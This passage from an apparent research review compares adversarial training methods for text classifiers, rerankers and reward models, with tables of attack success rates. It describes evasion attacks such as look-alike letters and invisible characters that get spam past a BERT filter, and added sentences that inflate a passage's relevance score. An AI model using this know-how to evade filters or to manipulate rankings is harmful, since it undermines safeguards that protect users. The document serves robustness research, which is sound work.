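Training on word replacements mostly made the model worse, while training on imitations helped in every round. TextFooler's word replacements had fooled the original model 96% of the time, compared with 78% for the imitations, so an attack's success rate poorly predicted how useful its examples were for training.

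Wrong labels may explain part of the harm, since only 51% of a sample of TextFooler's examples still had the correct label. They can't explain all of it, because a simpler imitation method improved results even though only 39% of its labels were correct. The imitations also need human attacks, although about 1,000 were enough to help in the later rounds. Nobody wrote new attacks against the retrained models, which might have done worse once people adapted to them.

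### Evidence from 2026

Training a model on a few kinds of edit can protect it against some others. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained a BERT spam filter on messages with inserted characters or invisible characters, then tested it on seven other kinds of edit. The table shows how much of the altered spam the filter caught for three of those seven.

| Edit to the message | No training on edits | Trained on two other edits | Trained on all edits |
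|---|---|---|---|
| Altered spacing | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Hidden codes that reorder text | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

Salman and colleagues conclude that protection extends almost fully to similar edits but only partly to different ones, because a gap of 19.8 points remains for look-alike letters. Their figures also suggest that protection carried over to a very different edit, though not enough for a reliable filter. The filter already caught at least 94% of the messages with simple character edits, so it had little room to improve on those. For look-alike letters, training on the other two edits achieved about two thirds of the possible gain, compared with half for spacing.

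Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) ran a harder test in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* by searching for new attacks on each model after retraining it. One of their models was a reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. In the first three attacks below, a program edited an irrelevant passage until it ranked first or 512 steps had passed. In the last, the program added an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage, and the attack succeeded if the passage's score rose. The table gives the attacks' success rates, so lower is better.

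| Training | Typos and word shuffles | Token swaps guided by gradients | Swaps suggested by a language model | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 21.1% |
| Typos and word shuffles | 75.6% | 95.2% | 90.7% | 23.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 85.2% | 88.3% | 91.4% | 21.8% |
| Added text | 96.2% | 100% | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| Paraphrases | 95.9% | 98.3% | 94.5% | 21.1% |
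| Combined | 80.8% | 94.5% | 92.4% | 0.3% |

Training on typos gave some protection against gradient-guided swaps. The success rate barely changed, but the attacker needed an average of 106 steps instead of 62. Training on typos did nothing against added sentences. Training on added text almost eliminated that weakness but slightly increased vulnerability to the other attacks. In a reward model, however, training on added text also lowered the success rate of typo attacks, from 93.3% to 85.0%.

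The combined training, which left out paraphrases but included small shifts of the word vectors, gave the broadest protection. A persistent search still defeated the reranker in most cases. The models retrained on SEARs had remaining error rates of 1.4% and 3.4%, but these might have been much higher if the models had also faced a new search.

Paraphrase training protected the reranker poorly when Tamber and colleagues tested it against other kinds of edit. Its benefits are clearer when the test also consists of paraphrases. *RoParQ* (2025) reports that such training made small language models about as consistent across rewordings as larger ones. In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) replaced written paraphrases with changes to a model's internal vectors. Their program learned harmful shifts in these vectors that were meant to preserve the meaning, and they trained the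 model to answer well despite them. This raised its win rate on the least favourable wording of each request by 0.5 to 4 percentage points over ordinary training.

Ordinary training on a task can make a model much less sensitive to edits, so training on edited examples needs to be compared with it. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026), edits to programming problems lowered the original models' performance by an average of 78.2%. The drop was 12.8% after training on unedited problems and 8.2% after training on edited ones.
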